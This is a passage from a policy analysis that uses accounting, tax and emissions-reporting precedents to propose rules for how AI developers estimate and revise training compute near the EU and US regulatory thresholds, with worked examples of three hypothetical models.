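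The disappearance of the gap at zero in annual profits is another reason to doubt that companies switched completely from adjusting their accounts to measures like cutting advertising. Both methods turn a small loss into a profit just above zero, so the gap would have remained if companies had changed methods but still avoided small losses.

Recent work suggests that adjusting the accounts is still common. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, start from the fact that bringing profit forward reduces it later. A company that understates its bad debts has higher accounting charges later, while one that cuts its advertising later loses sales, and so cash. Among companies whose profit had risen slightly without any growth in sales, the later results fitted a mixture of 65% accounting adjustments and 35% changes to the business.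 For companies that just met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, the results fitted accounting adjustments alone, probably because managers can revise an estimate in the last weeks of a quarter but have little time to change the business.

These shares come from fitting a simplified model to averages, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a survey in which 7.9% of executives said they would alter an assumption, most likely because executives understate what they do to the accounts. A few researchers think the whole field exaggerates the problem. Gerakos and colleagues cite Ball, who finds it implausible that academics can detect widespread distortion in published figures when auditors, who see far more and have reason to look, cannot.

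### Changes that companies disclose

A manager who revises an estimate has to disclose the change if it is material. Knowing how well this requirement works would be useful for compute rules, but the evidence so far is indirect. Finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that companies change the assumptions behind their lawsuit reserves and asset write-downs to meet targets. One compared such decisions to a screwdriver: "you turn the screws just a little bit so that it fits". Each change may be too small to require disclosure.

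None of these studies separates the changes that companies disclosed from those they did not. Discretionary accruals combine both kinds with ordinary errors of judgement, so the studies cannot show how often companies disclose a change of estimate that helps them reach a target, or whether investors discount the resulting profit. Finance chiefs did say that investors are more forgiving of a missed target when the company can show that accruals caused the shortfall and sales held up. This is some support for requiring a breakdown of the causes, although it concerns companies that wanted to explain themselves.

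### How the same pressure could affect compute

The accounting evidence supports a moderate version of the substitution argument. When rules and auditors make one kind of choice riskier, companies shift some of their effort to choices that are harder to challenge or cost them more, and they give up some of it.

If the developer of Model X had to use the hardware-based method and could not switch, its figure would be 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to remove a little over 0.17 × 10^25 to get under the European threshold. It could, for example, reduce the training data from 15 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, which would save 0.18 × 10^25 and bring the total to 0.99 × 10^25. The model would be weaker, but the regulator would have no complaint, because the training compute really would be lower.

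The developer could also publish its synthetic data and use the European exception for public data. If generating that data took two-thirds of the 0.27 × 10^25 FLOP spent on generation, the reported total would again be 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP. This time Model X would be no weaker, but competitors could use the data.

Publishing the data, like cutting the advertising budget, is a real decision with drawbacks, and a rule about consistent methods does not restrict it. A regulator who requires a consistent method should therefore expect more pressure on the definition of what counts. How much more is uncertain because the evidence from accounting is mixed.

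### Where compute differs from profit

Accounting adjustments usually reverse. A company that understates its bad debts, for example, has to record the loss when the customers fail to pay. Finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that they hope growth will cover the difference, but that small adjustments can build up into a large write-off if it does not. Reversal limits how long a company can make its results look better this way, and researchers such as Gerakos and colleagues can look for it.

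A company that reports some of next year's profit early will have less to report next year, but an error in a finished model's compute figure does not reverse in this way. If the developer of Model X leaves out the generation work, no later figure will be too high by the same amount. If the developer then trains a new model from Model X and adds up the compute of both, the new total will also be too low. Leaving out compute is therefore more tempting than reporting profit early, and somebody has to find the omission in the developer's records because later figures won't correct it.

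Developers also report much less often. A listed American company publishes 80 quarterly profits in 20 years, and researchers can pool thousands of companies. Only tens of models are near or above the European threshold. If a regulator expected four models just below it and found eight, that would be weak evidence of manipulation, because chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty. With so few models, a regulator has to examine each estimate individually. However, a developer faces the temptation to manipulate only when it plans or finishes a large model, rather than every three months like a finance chief.

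The largest difference between financial reporting and compute reporting is probably the stock market, which puts pressure on managers to hit targets and reacts badly when they miss. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 80.7% of executives said that missing a target creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, and 60% said that outsiders might suspect hidden problems. More than three-quarters agreed that managers want to hit targets partly to protect their reputations. No analyst forecasts a model's training FLOP, so AI developers have less reason than finance chiefs to want a particular number, except near a threshold.

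But developers also have less to fear from a bad reputation. Executives believe that a reputation for unclear or unreliable figures lowers a company's share price, and analysts question them about the assumptions behind their profits. Investors have little reason to ask what utilisation a developer assumed. If the developer of Model X reports 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.17 × 10^25, nobody who relied on the figure loses money or sues, and the developer faces no consequences unless an authority discovers the difference.

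## Declaring one method and keeping it across models

Few people rely on a developer's compute figure, so developers have little commercial reason to prepare it the same way for each model. Their documentation is uneven too. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) compared the documentation of 41 openly available language models, or groups of models, with 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. They also followed ten families of models from one release to the next. On the four requirements about compute, they found six cases where a later release added a disclosure and ten where it dropped one. Only two of the 41 entries gave the compute of the final training run in enough detail to meet the requirement. Some others gave chip-hours or a compute budget but did not explain the method or separate the stages.

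The audit covers disclosure, not calculation, so it cannot show how often developers changed their methods. It also leaves out models with private parameters, including many of the largest. Still, it gives no reason to expect developers to be consistent when they don't have to be.

A consistency rule would require each developer to declare in advance how it will estimate training compute and then use that method for every similar model. Paragraph 13 of IAS 8 does the same for accounting policies. The European guidelines and the California and New York laws contain no such rule, so a regulator would have to design one.

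### The method statement

The developer would file a method statement with the regulator before starting the main training run. At that point, the developer does not know what utilisation the chips will achieve and may not know how much data it will generate. After the run, it could calculate the total in several ways and pick one. The developer could file the statement alongside the notification that Erben and colleagues propose for when it commits resources to the run, because it needs a forecast then anyway.

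The statement needs to include the full formula, because "architecture-based" could mean 6PD, a version that adds attention, or one that counts generated tokens. Boilerplate causes the same problem in accounting. Paragraph 27D of the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* favors an account of how the company applied the rules to its own circumstances over a summary of the rules.

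Next, the developer lists every kind of work in the training process and states whether each counts toward the compute total. The list includes work such as fine-tuning, generating data, producing sample answers for reinforcement learning and repeating calculations to save memory. The developer can choose only for items that the law doesn't already include or exclude.

The statement also gives a source for each input, both for the forecast and for the final figure. For example, D could come from the training log, including repeated passes over the data. Utilisation could come from measurements of the developer's last large run for the forecast, and from the chips' counters for the final figure. The developer of Model X could then have forecast 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP, which assumes 38% utilisation, only if its last run had achieved 38%.

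Rounding the inputs can move a compute estimate across a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. A model with 104 billion parameters and 16.4 trillion training tokens needs 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP under the standard formula. If the developer first rounds the inputs to 100 billion and 16 trillion, the result is 0.96 × 10^25. The developer should therefore leave the inputs unrounded, compare the result with the threshold, and only then round it.

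The rule has to cover models somewhat below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or developers could avoid it by choosing a method that gives a lower estimate. Erben and colleagues report that architecture-based and hardware-based estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. A floor of 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover nearly every model whose estimate could exceed the threshold under another method.

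A developer should also give every regulator the same figure unless the regulators' definitions differ, in which case it should name the definition that causes the difference. Similarly, American taxpayers may calculate income differently for tax than in their own books but must be able to reconcile the two, according to *Changes in Accounting Methods* (2021), a manual for Internal Revenue Service examiners.

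Requiring developers to report the same figure to both regulators would help most near the American threshold of 10^26. A model of that size is far above the European threshold, so its developer gains nothing by reporting a low figure to the EU. A low figure would be useful in California, but the developer would then have to understate its compute to the EU as well, for no benefit there.

The statement should stay in force until the developer has grounds for a change, as accounting policies and tax methods do. If it expired after three years, say, a developer could delay a training run by a few weeks and choose a new method.

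### Models Y and Z

Whether fixing the method makes a difference depends on the developer's other models. Suppose the developer of Model X also trains Models Y and Z.

Model Y has 120 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, so 6PD gives 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. But its developer saved computation by keeping a rotating 60% of the parameters frozen, or unchanged, at any one time. A frozen parameter takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, as Erben and colleagues explain, because training doesn't calculate how to adjust it. The average is therefore 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.8 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a total of 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster records give the same total, since 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each ran for 26 days at a measured utilisation of 41%.

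Model Z is an ordinary dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15.8 trillion tokens. Training took 25 days on the same cluster at a measured utilisation of 45%, and the two methods give almost the same compute estimate.

| Model | Architecture-based (6PD), × 10^25 FLOP | Hardware-based, × 10^25 FLOP | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Y | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
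| Z | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A developer who can choose a method for each model reports all three below 10^25. If it has to use 6PD throughout, only Y crosses the threshold. If it has to use the hardware-based method throughout, only X does. (A duty to report the higher figure would put both X and Y above.)

Applying either method consistently brings one more model under the law, but not necessarily the right one. Under the Commission's definition, Model X used about 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and Model Y about 0.92 × 10^25. The hardware-based method classifies all three models correctly. The plain formula leaves out X and places duties on Y's developer that the law was not meant to impose.

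Gaps of this size are not unusual. In Erben and colleagues' comparison of 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a wide spread of 0.68 either way. The factor is 1.3 for Model X and 1.25 for Model Y.

### Choosing a method with future models in mind

A developer who plans to train only X and Z would declare the architecture-based method, and one who plans to train only Y and Z would declare the hardware-based method. Neither would cross the threshold. The rule therefore affects only developers who train some models like X and others like Y.

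Even then, the developer chooses which kind of model crosses the threshold. If it plans five models like X and one like Y, it can declare 6PD, accept the duties for one model and avoid them for five. In general, only the smaller group will cross. Developers tend to reuse a training process that works, so a company that generates a lot of its own data for one model will probably do so for the next. Nearly all its models would then be like X, and a consistency rule alone would achieve very little.

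A careful developer could do better still by declaring a more detailed formula that counts 6 FLOP for each active parameter and 4 for each frozen one, but leaves out generated data. The adjustment for frozen parameters is correct, and the formula never changes. In units of 10^25 FLOP, it gives 0.90 for X, 0.92 for Y and 0.95 for Z, all below the threshold. Adding the compute used to generate the data brings X back to 1.17, which is why the list of what counts has to follow the law.

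One response is to make developers declare their method early, when they know less about their future models. Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. A developer at the proposed floor of 0.3 × 10^25 would therefore be about a year away from the threshold, and it may not yet know how it will train the model that crosses it. Early declaration would not work on established developers, who already know which models they plan to train near the threshold.

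Another response is to borrow from tax law. Section 446(a) of the Internal Revenue Code requires taxpayers to compute taxable income by the method they regularly use in their own books (U.S. Code, *General rule for methods of accounting*, 2024). A compute rule could likewise make developers declare the method they already use to budget for training runs. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful internal accounts because compute is so expensive. Managers need realistic figures to reserve thousands of chips, and an inspector can check the declared method against the company's planning documents.

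Many developers probably use both methods internally, since researchers use 6PD to design a model while the cluster team tracks chip-hours. The rule would therefore have to specify which documents count. The chip budget is the best candidate because underestimating it has real consequences. Choosing it would push most developers towards the hardware-based method, and in that respect the rule would resemble one that prescribes a method.

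### Consistent figures that are too low

A developer can apply one method consistently and still underestimate compute every time. If the developer of Model X declares an assumed utilisation of 30%, the hardware-based estimate falls from 1.17 to 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP, and keeping that assumption for later models will make their estimates too low as well.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows how much the utilisation figure matters. Its developers applied the European hardware formula to their larger model, using the utilisation they had measured for each stage of training on a smaller one. The total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 65% of what the chips could have done at peak speed and about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% throughout. The report describes the 30% assumption as "conservative", which is true in the sense that it avoids exaggerating the cluster's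 efficiency. But it also lowers the compute estimate, which favours a developer near a legal threshold, although this model was far too small for the difference to matter.

The method statement should therefore require measured utilisation wherever measurements exist. A developer could still lower the estimate by using different periods for different inputs. Model X's cluster averaged 45% utilisation over 30 days, including time lost to faults and restarts. If its developer counts only the 25.5 days on which training advanced for L but keeps the 30-day average for U, the estimate drops to 0.99 × 10^25. Either period is acceptable, but the statement has to require the same one for both inputs.

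Someone also has to check that the inputs are accurate. No regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A method statement at least gives an inspector a written commitment to test the figure against. Without one, a developer can defend almost any calculation as the one it thought appropriate.

Accounting and tax rules require more than consistency. When no standard covers a transaction, paragraph 10 of IAS 8 requires a company to develop a policy that gives information that is neutral and complete in all material respects. The IRS instructs examiners in its manual that consistency alone does not make a method accurate, and section 446(b) lets the government impose another method if the taxpayer's does not clearly reflect income. A compute regulator would need a similar power to reject a declared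 method. The current European guidelines make rejection difficult because they accept any method within the 30% margin.

### Which models are similar

Paragraph 16 of IAS 8 makes an exception for transactions that differ in substance from earlier ones. Such an exception could weaken consistency more in training compute estimates than in accounting, because an AI developer can describe almost every model as a new architecture, while a retailer rarely starts a new kind of business.

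BitNet, a design that stores most parameters in a single bit, shows what a developer could gain. It replaces most multiplications with additions, which use much less energy. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, but they also suggest that the 6 in 6PD might fall as low as 0.16, which is 6 divided by the 38-fold energy saving. For a model with the parameters and data of Model Y, the estimate would then be 0.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

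Energy is the wrong basis for counting compute because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Replacing the multiplications leaves the additions, so a plain count would fall by roughly half, not 97%. But a developer that adopted the 0.16 figure for its first BitNet model could claim it had not changed its method, because it had never trained such a model before.

A narrower definition of a new case would prevent this. Two models could count as similar if they meet two conditions:

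- the developer can fill in every term of the declared formula for both models, from the declared sources;
- neither model's training involves a kind of work that is missing from the statement's list.

A developer that thinks its declared formula fits a similar model badly would have to apply for a change of method and justify it, and could not treat the model as a new case. Models X, Y and Z are all similar by this definition. Freezing parameters removes some work but adds no new kind of work, so if the developer of Model Y had declared 6PD, it would have to use 6PD until it had permission to adjust the formula.

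Mixture-of-experts models are a good test of a declared method, because many developers have moved to them from dense models. For example, a model might have 400 billion parameters, with 50 billion active for each token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. The Commission's annex defines P as the total number of parameters, which is right for the dense models it is meant for. For this model, that definition gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the 0.60 × 10^25 from counting only active parameters. No regulator could insist on the higher figure, so a developer whose statement copied the annex would have to change its method, and could try to add other changes at the same time.

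The solution is to define P from the start as the average number of parameters used to process a token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so the same definition covers dense and sparse models. Erben and colleagues recommend counting active parameters, and *Thomson* does so in its architecture-based check.

The definition works less well for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from finished dense models. Suppose a developer combines ten models that each took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission counts the compute that trained all the combined parameters, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, because this is more practical, though they concede that developers could use it to hide compute. A developer who has only trained dense models from scratch may not have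 listed inherited parameters, and the model would then be a new case. The regulator should therefore write the list itself and include techniques that some developers have not used yet.

Near-identical models are easier to handle, because a method statement already binds the developer and so covers them however the law counts them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) leaves open how to treat two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, but suggests that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of single models.

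### New companies

A developer whose declared method became inconvenient could set up a new company, which would have no earlier method to keep. Casper and colleagues define a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. A consistency rule would need that definition and should extend it to companies under common control. Paragraph 10 of IAS 8 is also useful here, since it requires accounting policies to reflect economic substance and not merely legal form.

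European law gives developers a reason to try this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

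Suppose the developer of Model Z, which took 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP to train, passes the model to a sister company, which trains it further with 0.30 × 10^25 FLOP. The sister company falls just short of the one-third test, since a third of the original compute is 0.32 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the finished model took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The test is only indicative, and the Commission could treat the two companies as one. A rule that bound the whole group to one method statement and one total would apply whether or not the Commission did so.

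Publishing a half-trained model could have the same effect. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute behind open resources obtained free from others. But Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

A start-up with independent founders should be free to choose its method, even if the founders used to work for a large developer. Cases will be harder when a new company takes over a cluster, a partly trained model and most of a team from another company. The two companies may not be under common control on paper, so the rule should also cover a company that continues another's training run.

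### Consent in American tax law

American tax law is stricter than IAS 8, which leaves a change of policy to the company and its auditor. Section 446(e) requires a taxpayer to obtain the government's consent before it computes income under a new method.

A taxpayer applies to change its accounting method on Form 3115. For changes on a published list, the IRS's consent is automatic if the taxpayer files the form with its return and meets all the conditions. For other changes, the taxpayer must pay a fee and receive a letter ruling before using the new method. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 3115* require a separate form for each unrelated item, so a taxpayer cannot combine a doubtful change with a reasonable one.

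Consent usually comes with an adjustment for earlier years. In the IRS manual's example, a business has recorded income and expenses when cash moved and now wants to record them when they arise. At the end of the previous year, its customers owed it $120,000 and it owed $100,000. These amounts had not yet counted under the old method and belong to a past year under the new one, so without an adjustment they would never enter taxable income. The business therefore adds the $20,000 difference to its taxable income, and it can generally spread such an increase over four years.

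The IRS also rewards taxpayers who apply in time to change methods by generally not forcing them to change their treatment of the same item for earlier years. If a taxpayer switches without consent, the IRS may put it back on its old method, according to the IRS's *Accounting Method Basics*.

The new-case problem also arises in tax law. A company that treats an item differently because the underlying facts have changed has not changed its method and needs no consent. In *Conmac Investments v. Commissioner*, a company that leased out farmland relied on this exception, but the Tax Court held that it had needed consent, according to EY's *Company leasing farmland impermissibly changed accounting methods, Tax Court holds* (2023). A compute regulator could expect similar disputes about new architectures and would need someone to decide them.

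Requiring consent to change methods would be easier for compute than for tax, because there are so few models that officials could read every application. Training need not be delayed, since the developer can report under its old method while it waits for an answer.

But tax law has a safeguard that compute accounting lacks. A tax method mostly determines when income is counted, not whether it is, and when a taxpayer changes methods, an adjustment for past years recovers any income that neither method would have counted. No similar adjustment recovers compute left out of a finished model's total, so the official who consents to a change of method would have to decide correctly the first time.

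Requiring consent to change methods also doesn't restrict the initial choice. A taxpayer filing its first return may adopt any permissible method, and a developer filing its first method statement would have the same freedom unless the rules prescribed a method.

### One method for everyone

The European Commission already has some power to do this. Article 53(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, lets it set out measurement and calculation methods so that technical documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission had not used this power when RTR, Austria's telecommunications regulator, last described it. The power covers the documentation providers must keep, not the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself. But a provider that had to document 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP would struggle to use a different calculation to claim it was below the threshold.

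The main argument for prescribing a method is that it makes figures comparable between developers. A declared method makes one company's figures comparable over time, but two companies with identical copies of Model X could still declare different methods. If one reported 0.90 and the other 1.17, only the second would have extra duties, which is hard to defend in a law that is supposed to treat equal models equally.

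Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and does not depend on how the developer trained the model. It also reveals less, since chip numbers and running times are less sensitive than parameter counts and training data size, which are often trade secrets.

The hardware-based method fits the European definition badly because the definition lets developers leave out certain kinds of work. Erben and colleagues explain that chip records cannot separate two processes that share a chip, so a developer would need separate hardware for the work that counts, or would have to estimate the excluded work and subtract it. For this reason, they advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. The method also misses work on other companies' machines, for example when a developer pays to generate data with a rival's model. An architecture-based count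 handles exclusions more easily because it assigns operations to each technique, but it requires a complete account of how the developer trained the model.

Perhaps because of these difficulties, the annex to the same study recommends calculating both figures and taking their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP for both X and Y and 0.96 × 10^25 for Z. The formula leaves the developer no choice of method, but it still puts Y on the wrong side of the threshold. Averaging only helps when the two errors are similar in size and opposite in direction. For X and Y, one method is roughly right and the other is wrong for a known reason, so it would be better to correct the wrong one.

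The Frontier Model Forum would let developers choose the method, mainly because training techniques change quickly and a developer who knows the details can pick a calculation that fits the techniques it used. If a regulator had prescribed a formula with only dense models in mind, it would have overstated compute eightfold for the mixture-of-experts model above. Letting developers choose also protects secrets, since a developer who does not want to reveal its parameter count can use chip records instead.

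But the Forum's own procedure shows the risk, because it puts a rough hardware-based check before any more precise calculation. Suppose a developer takes this as permission to stop as soon as a figure is below the threshold. Y and Z pass at the first step, with 0.92 and 0.97. X fails with 1.17, so the developer moves on to 6PD and reports 0.90. All three models are then reported as below the threshold, although the developer followed a reasonable engineering routine. Casper and colleagues count the Forum's context-dependent calculations among the guidelines that would create loopholes.

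Declaring a method requires developers to reveal less than either alternative, because the statement contains formulas and sources but no values. A regulator could even publish it. Each developer can also choose a method that suits it, but can't choose a new one for every model. The weakness is that figures from different companies are harder to compare. For a threshold, this kind of comparability matters most, because the figure's main purpose is to decide which companies have extra duties.

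A prescribed hardware-based method therefore seems better in the long run, with an architecture-based calculation for work that the law excludes or that ran on someone else's machines. The regulator should review the threshold at the same time. If hardware-based figures are higher on average, prescribing them would bring more models under the law without a vote to lower the threshold. Regulators would also have to resist adjusting the method too often. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to change as often as every quarter or half-year. That would keep the standards current with new techniques but could leave few figures comparable with those from the year before.

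Until a regulator can settle these questions, requiring developers to declare their method is more realistic than prescribing a formula, because it needs no agreement on which formula is best. Developers would still need method statements even after a regulator prescribes a formula, because the formula would not specify which of their logs and counters to take the numbers from.

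## Changing the method or revising a reported figure

A developer that declares its method in advance will still have to revise some figures. Its chips may run faster than it forecast, an engineer may find a mistake in the token log, or the formula may no longer fit how the developer trains its models. IAS 8 treats a revision as a change of policy, a change of estimate or the correction of an error, and these categories only partly fit training compute.

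### Sorting the changes

For training compute, the policy is the choice of which work the figure covers. The estimate is the figure, which the developer calculates using a technique, such as 6PD, and inputs, such as utilisation. An error, as in accounting, is a misuse of information available to the developer.

| Change | Category under IAS 8 | Effect on earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 6PD to hardware logs | Estimate, because only the technique is new | None |
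| Replacing assumed with measured utilisation | Estimate if the measurement is new; error if the developer already had it | None for an estimate; correction for an error |
| Adding the compute that generated synthetic data | Policy if the law left the matter open; error if the law already required it | Recalculation in both cases |
| Correcting a token count | Error if the training log showed the right number | Correction |
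| Replacing a forecast with the final figure | Estimate | None |

Synthetic data is the hardest case. A recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the European Commission includes it when the data are private. A developer that left it out of a European figure has therefore probably made an error. California's law has no rule on synthetic data, so adding it to a figure reported there would be a change of policy. Specialists also disagree about what to count. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the recital supports including it.

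Model X's developer first reported 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated with 6PD, and now wants to use hardware logs, which give 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. This changes both the technique and what the figure covers, because the logs include the generation work and the original estimate did not. Adding that work to the 6PD estimate also gives 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole increase comes from the wider coverage.

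### What happens if a regulator copies IAS 8

Without that separation, the developer of Model X could call the whole revision a change of estimate, arguing that it always meant to report cumulative compute and has only found a better way to measure it. IAS 8 would support this argument, because it treats a new measurement technique as a change of estimate and does the same when a change is hard to classify. The figure of 0.90 would then stand, and the developer would use the logs only for later models.

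If the next model were an exact copy of Model X, the developer would report 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP for it. Readers would see 30% growth that never happened, and only the copy would fall under the European rules for systemic risk. The rule can also work against a developer. If the developer of Model Y reported 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP using 6PD and then switched to hardware logs, Model Y would stay above the European threshold even though the logs give 0.92 × 10^25.

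In accounting, a new estimate changes the remaining depreciation on a machine a company already owns, and the IASB requires companies to adjust an asset's value in the current accounts when a new estimate affects it. A finished training run has no remaining years over which to spread a difference. A regulator could treat training compute like the current value of a building and require the developer to update it, which would fit the European duty to keep a model's documentation up to date. The regulator would have to state this requirement, because a developer could otherwise treat the figure like last year's depreciation, which a new estimate doesn't change, and leave it alone.

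A stricter rule would require developers to restate earlier figures whenever a new technique changes them significantly. IAS 8 leaves old estimates unchanged mainly because new information usually concerns new circumstances. That reason is much weaker for compute, because the number of operations in a finished run is fixed and a better measurement cannot reflect later events. Restating would also take little work compared with restating financial accounts, since a developer has only a few models near the threshold.

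There are good objections to such a rule. Developers may have deleted the logs they need, and an exemption for missing records would reward them for deleting more. The rule must therefore also require developers to keep the logs for as long as the model is on the market. A new method may also be worse than the old one. A developer that moved from hardware logs to 6PD could restate Model X from 1.17 down to 0.90, so the regulator has to approve the method before the developer applies it to old models. A restatement can also upset plans that developers and their customers made years earlier based on a model's legal status.

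The last objection is about the legal consequences of a new figure, which the law can limit separately. On balance, restating compute figures seems better than following the treatment in IAS 8, at least for models that are still on the market and above the proposed floor of 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How greenhouse gas reporting handles new methods

Training compute is more like emissions than like profit, because compute and emissions are both physical quantities that people usually calculate instead of measuring directly. Emissions reporting rules are also closer to the stricter approach.

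The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes the methods that countries use for their national emissions inventories. Its 2006 guidelines tell a country that adopts a better method to recalculate the whole series of annual figures, so that a trend reflects real changes in emissions. Sometimes the country lacks the data to apply the new method to early years. It can then use the overlap technique, which means running both methods for the years where it has the data and scaling the older figures by the average ratio between them:

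y₀ = x₀ × (1/n) × Σ(yᵢ/xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the old-method figure for the early year, y₀ is its replacement, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the old-method and new-method figures for year i of the n years that both methods cover.

If an older model's hardware logs no longer exist, a developer could try to estimate its hardware-based figure by multiplying its architecture-based (6PD) figure by the average ratio of the two estimates for other models. The ratio is 1.30 for Model X, 0.80 for Model Y and 1.02 for Model Z, which averages 1.04. An older model with a 6PD figure of 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP would come out at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold.

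That result is very unreliable, because the three ratios would put the older model anywhere from 0.78 to 1.26. The overlap technique only works if the two methods have a steady relationship, which they might have among models that the developer trained in the same way. For example, if the older model used about as much generated data as Model X, a ratio near 1.30 would be a reasonable guess. The developer should scale old figures only within such a group and mark the results as approximate.

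The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for companies, has a rule that would transfer more easily. A company compares its emissions with those of a base year. Under the Protocol's corporate standard, it recalculates the base-year emissions after a merger or sale, the discovery of a significant error, or a change of method or improvement in data that has a significant effect. It does not recalculate for growth in the business. The company decides what counts as significant but must apply that policy consistently.

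Developers need the same distinction between growth and revision, because many continue to train a model after releasing it. The European Commission treats a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. If the developer of Model Z adds 0.05 × 10^25 FLOP of training after release, the total rises from 0.97 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. The earlier figure was correct for its date, so the developer reports an addition instead of restating it.

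Emissions reporting commonly treats a revision as significant if it exceeds 5%. That test suits compute less well, because a smaller revision can still move a model across a threshold, as a 4% revision would for Model Z. A compute rule could require restatement for any revision that exceeds 5% or moves a model across a threshold.

Climate policy also has a precedent for revising a figure without changing its legal effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, a country's allowance depended on its base-year emissions. Once reviewers had settled the allowance, it stayed fixed for the commitment period, even if the country later recalculated its base-year emissions.

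### The disclosure for Model X

When the developer of Model X revises its figure, it should first show both results side by side:

| | First report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Method | 6PD | Hardware logs, with measured utilisation of 45% |
| Above the European threshold of 10^25 | No | **Yes** |
| Above the American thresholds of 10^26 | No | No |

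The reason for the change might read: "Our first figure counted only the tokens Model X trained on. It left out the compute used to generate private synthetic data and sample answers for reinforcement learning." This explanation is more useful than saying that the developer adopted a more accurate method, which would be true of almost any upward revision.

A reconciliation then shows how much each cause contributed. If generating the synthetic data took two-thirds of the missing compute, it looks like this:

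| Step | × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| First reported figure | 0.90 |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | +0.18 |
| Sample answers for reinforcement learning, including discarded attempts | +0.09 |
| Change of technique, for the same work | 0.00 |
| Unexplained difference | 0.00 |
| Revised figure | 1.17 |
| Total change | +0.27 (+30%) |

An inspector can test each line. At 2P per token, the synthetic data should correspond to about 9 trillion generated tokens and the sample answers to a little over 4 trillion. If the developer's storage records show only 3 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including rejected samples, something else must have used the rest of that compute. The line for unexplained differences is also necessary. Without it, the developer would have to assign every operation to a cause, and would probably add the remainder to whichever cause looked least suspicious.

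The developer should list increases and decreases separately. Suppose it publishes the synthetic data in the same month and claims the European exception for public data. Additions of 0.18 and 0.09 and a deduction of 0.18 would give a revised figure of 0.99, and a note with only the net change would show a routine increase of 10%. If the deduction is listed separately, the regulator can ask whether the exception applies to data that became public only after training. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the exception does not apply, since they refer to a model that "is trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible", but they do not settle the point.

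The Commission asks that notifications give compute to two significant figures. Rounding the revised figure for Model X to 1.2 × 10^25 would make the increase look like one third, so the reconciliation should keep at least one more digit.

Finally, the disclosure should give the date the developer first had the higher figure. European providers have two weeks to notify the Commission, and without that date nobody can tell whether they met the deadline.

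### Why figures change during development

Most revisions are innocent, because developers have to estimate compute before they have used it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, which can be well before the model is finished. Erben and colleagues divide development into six stages, and the developer knows more about the final total at each one. The last column of the table applies these stages to Model X, whose 30-day run was shorter than the two to six months that Erben and colleagues consider typical.

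| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Estimate for Model X, × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum computing capacity, approximate model size | 0.52–1.56, at 20–60% utilisation |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough numbers of parameters and tokens | About 0.9, from 6PD |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings | 0.90, from 6PD |
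| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | 0.98, at an expected 38% utilisation |
| Start of training | First day | First measurements of compute use | 1.17, if early utilisation of 45% continues |
| End of training | After the full run | Actual compute use | 1.17 |

Erben and colleagues propose a first notification at the fourth stage, before the developer has spent most of the compute. Their timing is approximate, and elsewhere in the study they put the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training. They also propose a fuller report after training and another when the model is final, giving developers at least two planned occasions to revise the first figure.

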